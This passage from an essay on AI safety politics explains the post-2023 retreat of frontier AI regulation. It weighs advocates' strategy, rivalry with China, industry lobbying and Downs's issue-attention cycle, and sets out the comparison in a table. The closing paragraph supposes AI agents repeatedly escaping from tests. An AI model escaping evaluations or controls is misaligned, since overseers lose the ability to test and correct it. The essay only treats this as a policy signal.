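Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues that advocates deliberately shut the public out, preferring closed meetings and long, technical blog posts. As early as May 2024, safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* named insularity, overly theoretical arguments, "weird or extreme views" and a long neglect of policy among the movement's mistakes, though they disagreed on which mattered most. Several also thought the call for a pause had been unhelpful. That view is hard to reconcile with the criticism that the movement shut the public out, since the pause letter was its most successful appeal to the public in 2023.

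One reader of Leicht's essay compared the situation with the American debate over a nuclear test ban in the 1950s and 1960s, when scientists who favoured a ban relied on their expertise and lost ground once equally qualified colleagues disagreed. Much the same happened at Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios, where Bengio and Russell sat with Andrew Ng. Another reader wanted advocates to present uncontrolled AI as a threat to the state itself, because governments cooperate against threats more readily than they respond to moral appeals. Leicht doubted that the word "security" would persuade anyone if the policies stayed the same. The renaming of the American testing centre partly supports him, because its remit changed too.

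Later events went against some of his other advice. He urged advocates to stay out of another fight in California like the one over SB 1047, and to avoid alliances with groups worried about jobs or data centres, for fear of tying safety to unpopular laws. Seven months later California passed SB 53, and child-safety groups then helped to stop Congress from overriding it. The state laws now impose the main standing duties on American frontier developers. He also saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, but by that November a Democratic senator was naming it as one of three priorities for his party.

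A more basic problem with blaming the retreat on advocates' strategy is that, by Leicht's own account, their methods hardly changed between 2023 and early 2025, yet they succeeded at first and failed later. Something else must have changed. Industry lobbying may be part of the explanation. By 2024, lobbyists were offering Congress the same service that safety researchers had offered ministers a year earlier, and there were far more of them.

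### The issue-attention cycle

Perhaps 2023 is the year that needs explaining. The economist Anthony Downs argued in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, that Americans rarely pay close attention to any domestic problem for long, even if it remains unsolved. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces the central passages, which describe five stages:

1. A problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public has not noticed it.
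2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is confident that the government can do something effective quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices from groups that benefit from the present arrangement.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about the problem, and a newer issue takes its place.
5. The problem gets less attention than at its peak, with occasional revivals.

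Frontier AI safety has followed this pattern quite closely. ChatGPT and the open letters brought sudden alarm in 2023, along with hopes of an agency or a treaty. In 2024 politicians began to talk about what strict rules might cost. The attacks of July 2026 seem to have brought one of the revivals Downs described. Whittlestone wrote in November 2025 that interest might rise again after a high-profile failure, and urged advocates to have proposals ready.

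Downs thought that bodies founded at the height of concern "almost always persist". B. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood tested this in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which a US federal organisation was founded, replaced or abolished. Most policy areas had a clear peak in this activity. In the five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak decade, including defence, welfare and education, it fell after the peak but remained on average 66% higher than before it. Governments replaced the original organisations far more often than they closed them without a replacement.

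That fairly describes what happened to the US AISI and its British counterpart. Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs had not settled whether people realise the costs before or after the government acts. The order matters because a programme that already has staff and a budget does not disappear when interest declines. Britain and the United States had created their institutes before enthusiasm faded, and the institutes survived. Congress had not passed a law by then, so there was no statutory duty that could remain in force.

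Downs's theory fits less well in other respects. It holds that issues fade because the public gets bored, but Americans' general concern about AI held steady after 2023. Downs was writing about attention rather than concern, but pollsters did not consistently measure how much priority voters gave AI, so it is unclear whether that priority rose and fell. Politicians also stayed interested in AI as a whole, and safety faded as an issue while the broader subject grew.

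The cycle is also hard to prove wrong, because it allows for a decline, institutions that outlast it, and a revival at any time. That covers most of what could have happened after 2023.

### Testing the explanations

The table shows how well each explanation, and rivalry with China, fits four facts. Europe's turn here includes the 2023 resistance to binding rules, France's change to the summit and the delay to the EU's high-risk rules.

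| Explanation | Congress's turn in 2024 | Europe's turn | Survival of state laws | Return in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | Partly; the argument was common, but DeepSeek's success came later | Partly; Europeans feared falling behind the United States too | Partly; disclosure does not delay a model | No; the rivalry had not eased |
| New governments | No; Democrats held the Senate and White House | No; Macron was president throughout | Yes; Trump did not control the states | No in Washington; possibly in Britain, under Burnham |
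| Industry influence | Yes | Partly; companies won delays, but the frontier duties stayed | Partly; it explains what the laws lost, not why they passed | No; developers were spending record sums |
| No catastrophe | Possibly, though only 14 months had passed since GPT-4 | Doubtful; resistance began in 2023 | No; states legislated after more than two quiet years | Yes |
| Advocates' strategy | Partly; the same methods had worked a year earlier | Unclear | No; a narrow coalition should have lost there too | No; incidents and company insiders revived the issue |
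| Attention cycle | Yes | Yes | No; states passed the laws after the peak | Yes, but it could not predict when |

Changes of government do not explain the retreat in general, because it began before the 2024 American election and safety returned to the political agenda while Trump was still president. The election explains why the retreat went as far as it did in Washington. Without Trump's victory, the reporting duty would probably have survived, and Congress might have written the US AISI into law.

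The advocates' weak coalition made the retreat easier and perhaps quicker, but cannot have started it. Rivalry with China had a similar effect because it gave opponents of regulation an argument that appealed to both parties.

Industry influence best explains which obligations disappeared. Federal and state legislators dropped the rules that companies disliked most and kept disclosure requirements. The clearest evidence comes from New York, where companies lobbied the governor before she sought to weaken the RAISE Act. In Congress, the companies' influence is much harder to separate from senators' own wish for growth, since either could have produced the 2024 roadmap. Comparing drafts from before and after meetings with lobbyists would help, but Schumer's group worked largely in private.

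The evidence also does not yet show whether politicians lost interest because there had been no catastrophe or because attention ordinarily declines, as Downs argued. Both explanations predict a quiet period followed by a revival when something goes wrong, but they differ on what happens next. If AI agents keep escaping from tests and politicians lose interest anyway, that will support Downs's account. If interest lasts as long as the incidents do, politicians were probably responding to the evidence of danger all along, and they had seen very little of it in 2024 and 2025.
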